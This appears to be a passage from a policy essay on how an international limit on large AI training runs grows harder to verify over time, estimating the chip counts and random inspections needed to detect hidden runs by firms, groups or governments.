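At first, the small firm and the group are easy to stop because they can't get 290,000 H100s without help from a large provider. After four years, both can rent enough chips through a few front companies. After six years, a group could buy 400 chips second-hand and put them in an ordinary commercial building, where satellites wouldn't detect them. After nine years, the required hardware would fit within the MIRI draft's exemption for small sites. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year,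 it would fit within the exemption after a little over four years instead.

A large developer's violation becomes harder to detect over time, even though the developer remains easy to find. The forbidden run would use 29 percent of a million H100s today and 0.04 percent after six years. For a 95 percent chance of catching the run, an inspector would need about 10 random checks of the developer's work today and about 7,500 after six years.

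Chip counts lose their value against a cheating government in the same way. China would have to divert only 400 of its 2.7 million chips, and inspectors would need about 20,000 random checks, instead of 299, for the same chance of detecting the diversion. Nearly all holdout states would already have enough chips, so they would no longer need foreign supplies. The enforcer would then have to rely mainly on informants, intelligence and limits on research, the measures that governments find hardest to verify and citizens find most intrusive.
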